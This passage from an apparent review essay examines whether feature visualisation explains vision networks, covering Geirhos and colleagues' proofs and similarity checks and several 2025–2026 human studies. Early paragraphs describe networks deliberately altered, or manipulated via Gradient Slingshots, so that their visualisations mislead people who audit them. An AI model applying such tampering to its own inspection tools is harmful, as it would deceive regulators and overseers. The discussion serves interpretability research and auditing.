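Their second method needs no additional classifier. It relies on synthetic images usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. They added parts to a ResNet-50 that become active only when activations exceed the levels photographs produce. The synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

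Geirhos and colleagues concede that deceiving people with a deliberately altered network may rarely be plausible. They offer the deception mainly as proof that an image can be unconnected to what a unit does with photographs. Anyone who examined the network's design could also find the added parts. But Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, found that the images can mislead even when a network's architecture is unchanged, and proposed a defence.

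In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that developers include feature visualisation in tests of AI applications. Developers who trained a network themselves can still use it that way, since they have no reason to deceive themselves, but a regulator auditing someone else's network cannot rely on the images alone.

### Whether synthetic images and photographs activate the same units

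Geirhos and colleagues next looked at an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a synthetic image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, in earlier layers as well as the last. They compared the activations in each layer using a rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units most. They rescaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and a synthetic cat, the synthetic cat scores 0.1.

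The score was near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, where a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

The measurement is more worrying than the altered networks because it was made on a network nobody had tampered with, but the conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including the many that have nothing to do with cats. A synthetic image has unusual colours and no normal background, so it could activate the same cat-related units as a photograph and still get a low score because the other units differ. Repeating the comparison with only the units that contribute to the "cat" score could test this. The published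 test also covers only class images made by one method. Synthetic images of curves could score higher, and Olah and colleagues had six other kinds of evidence for their curve detectors.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, like an X-ray that can reveal a fracture but cannot show that a patient is healthy.

### What the highest point of a function reveals

They also asked when synthetic images are guaranteed to be informative. In their proofs, a unit is a function that turns an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, into an activation. They assume that the search works perfectly and gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. The user must then predict the activation for any other image.

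Someone who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activations will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for most kinds of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

An example with two units, each taking a single pixel as input, shows why. Both output 0 for black and 1 for white, but one stays near 0 until the pixel is almost white, while the other rises nearly to 1 as soon as the pixel is lighter than black. The user gets the same four pieces of information about both units. For a mid-grey pixel, however, one outputs almost 0 and the other almost 1, so any prediction based on that information will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

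Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little. The table shows when the user can reliably tell even whether a new activation is closer to the highest or the lowest activation.

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained on data in the usual way | No |
| It consists of straight-line pieces, as in a ReLU network | No |
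| Its activation never changes faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is low |
| It is convex, or bowl-shaped | No |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes |
| It always gives the same activation | Yes |

The "No" for weighted sums depends on the choice of constraint. The proofs let each pixel vary separately between 0 and 1, so a unit with weights (0.9, 0.1) and one with weights (0.1, 0.9) share the same best image, (1, 1), and the same worst image, (0, 0), with the same activations of 1 and 0. Yet the image (1, 0) gives 0.9 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second. With a fixed norm, the best image would point along the weights, so the two units would have different best images. This is why activation maximisation recovered the weights (3, 4) exactly in the two-pixel example at the start. Changing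 the constraint would not fix the method for deep networks, because two of them can have the same peak and differ almost everywhere else.

The proofs concern guarantees that must hold for every function of a given kind and for every image. They show that badly behaved units are possible, not that training often produces them. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment predicted far better than chance, which is evidence that many real units are better behaved. The hypothetical user in the proofs also has no dataset examples, which most researchers would look at too. The proofs do rule out treating a synthetic image as sufficient evidence on its own, however good the search becomes.

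Geirhos and colleagues still call the method useful. They advise researchers to use it for exploring rather than confirming, and to combine it with other evidence such as dataset examples. They add that even this combination may fail, because others have shown how to manipulate dataset examples too.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have responded by changing how they make the images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) collect photographs of a class, or image patches that strongly activate a unit, and record how the activations in earlier layers are distributed. They then search for an image with a similar distribution instead of the one with the highest activation. This discourages repeated features, because an image with forty dog ears produces many more high activations in the ear units than a photograph does.

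The resulting images are easier to understand. In one study, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name or a set of photographs, and described some in their own words. VITAL did better than older methods on all three tasks. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, identified the class of 67% of VITAL's images for a ResNet-50, compared with 69% of real photographs and 13% of images made by MACO, a leading method from 2023.

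These results do not show that the images are more faithful to the network. VITAL takes its target from photographs, so the grass around an animal can get into the image too. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response. VITAL is also designed to match activations in earlier layers, which should make it easier for its images to score well on Geirhos and colleagues' similarity check. A high score would therefore be weaker evidence of faithfulness for VITAL than for a method that does not match those activations by design.

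*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) also gives new evidence that clearer images do not always have higher activations. It describes repeated searches for images that excite the brain's face area, according to a model that predicts brain responses. Every search produced something like a face, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends looking at the results of several searches to choose a representative image. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it again relies on judging images by eye.

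*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualisation to sparse-autoencoder features in a diffusion model, a network that creates a picture by removing noise in stages, and checks the resulting images against real data. For one feature, the synthetic images showed a human figure at two of the three stages where the feature was most active, and the dataset examples showed human figures too. At the third stage, the synthetic images were plain and uninformative.

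The newest human experiment casts some doubt on the earlier ones. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that people could choose between two photographs by elimination. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn, a participant can reject the photograph of corn without knowing what the unit detects. To test this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Accuracy should then have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants).

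So part of the accuracy in the experiments of 2020 and 2023 may have come from elimination. In the 2023 results, the ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, 83% against 80%, but the transformer did better relative to its own baseline. Elimination does not explain why participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images on the same network, since they could use it in both conditions.

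Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers and illustrated each one with a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described it in words. The analysis covers 377 people.

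The clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Four newer general-purpose networks of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. Features that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well people understood it. This agrees with the 2023 finding that better networks are not automatically easier to interpret, although six networks are too few to show much about correlations.

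Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, even though it had the lowest score for clicks. A researcher who finds an image convincing may likewise overestimate how well they understand the feature. Because participants always saw the synthetic image together with the photographs and maps, the experiment cannot show whether the synthetic image helped them.
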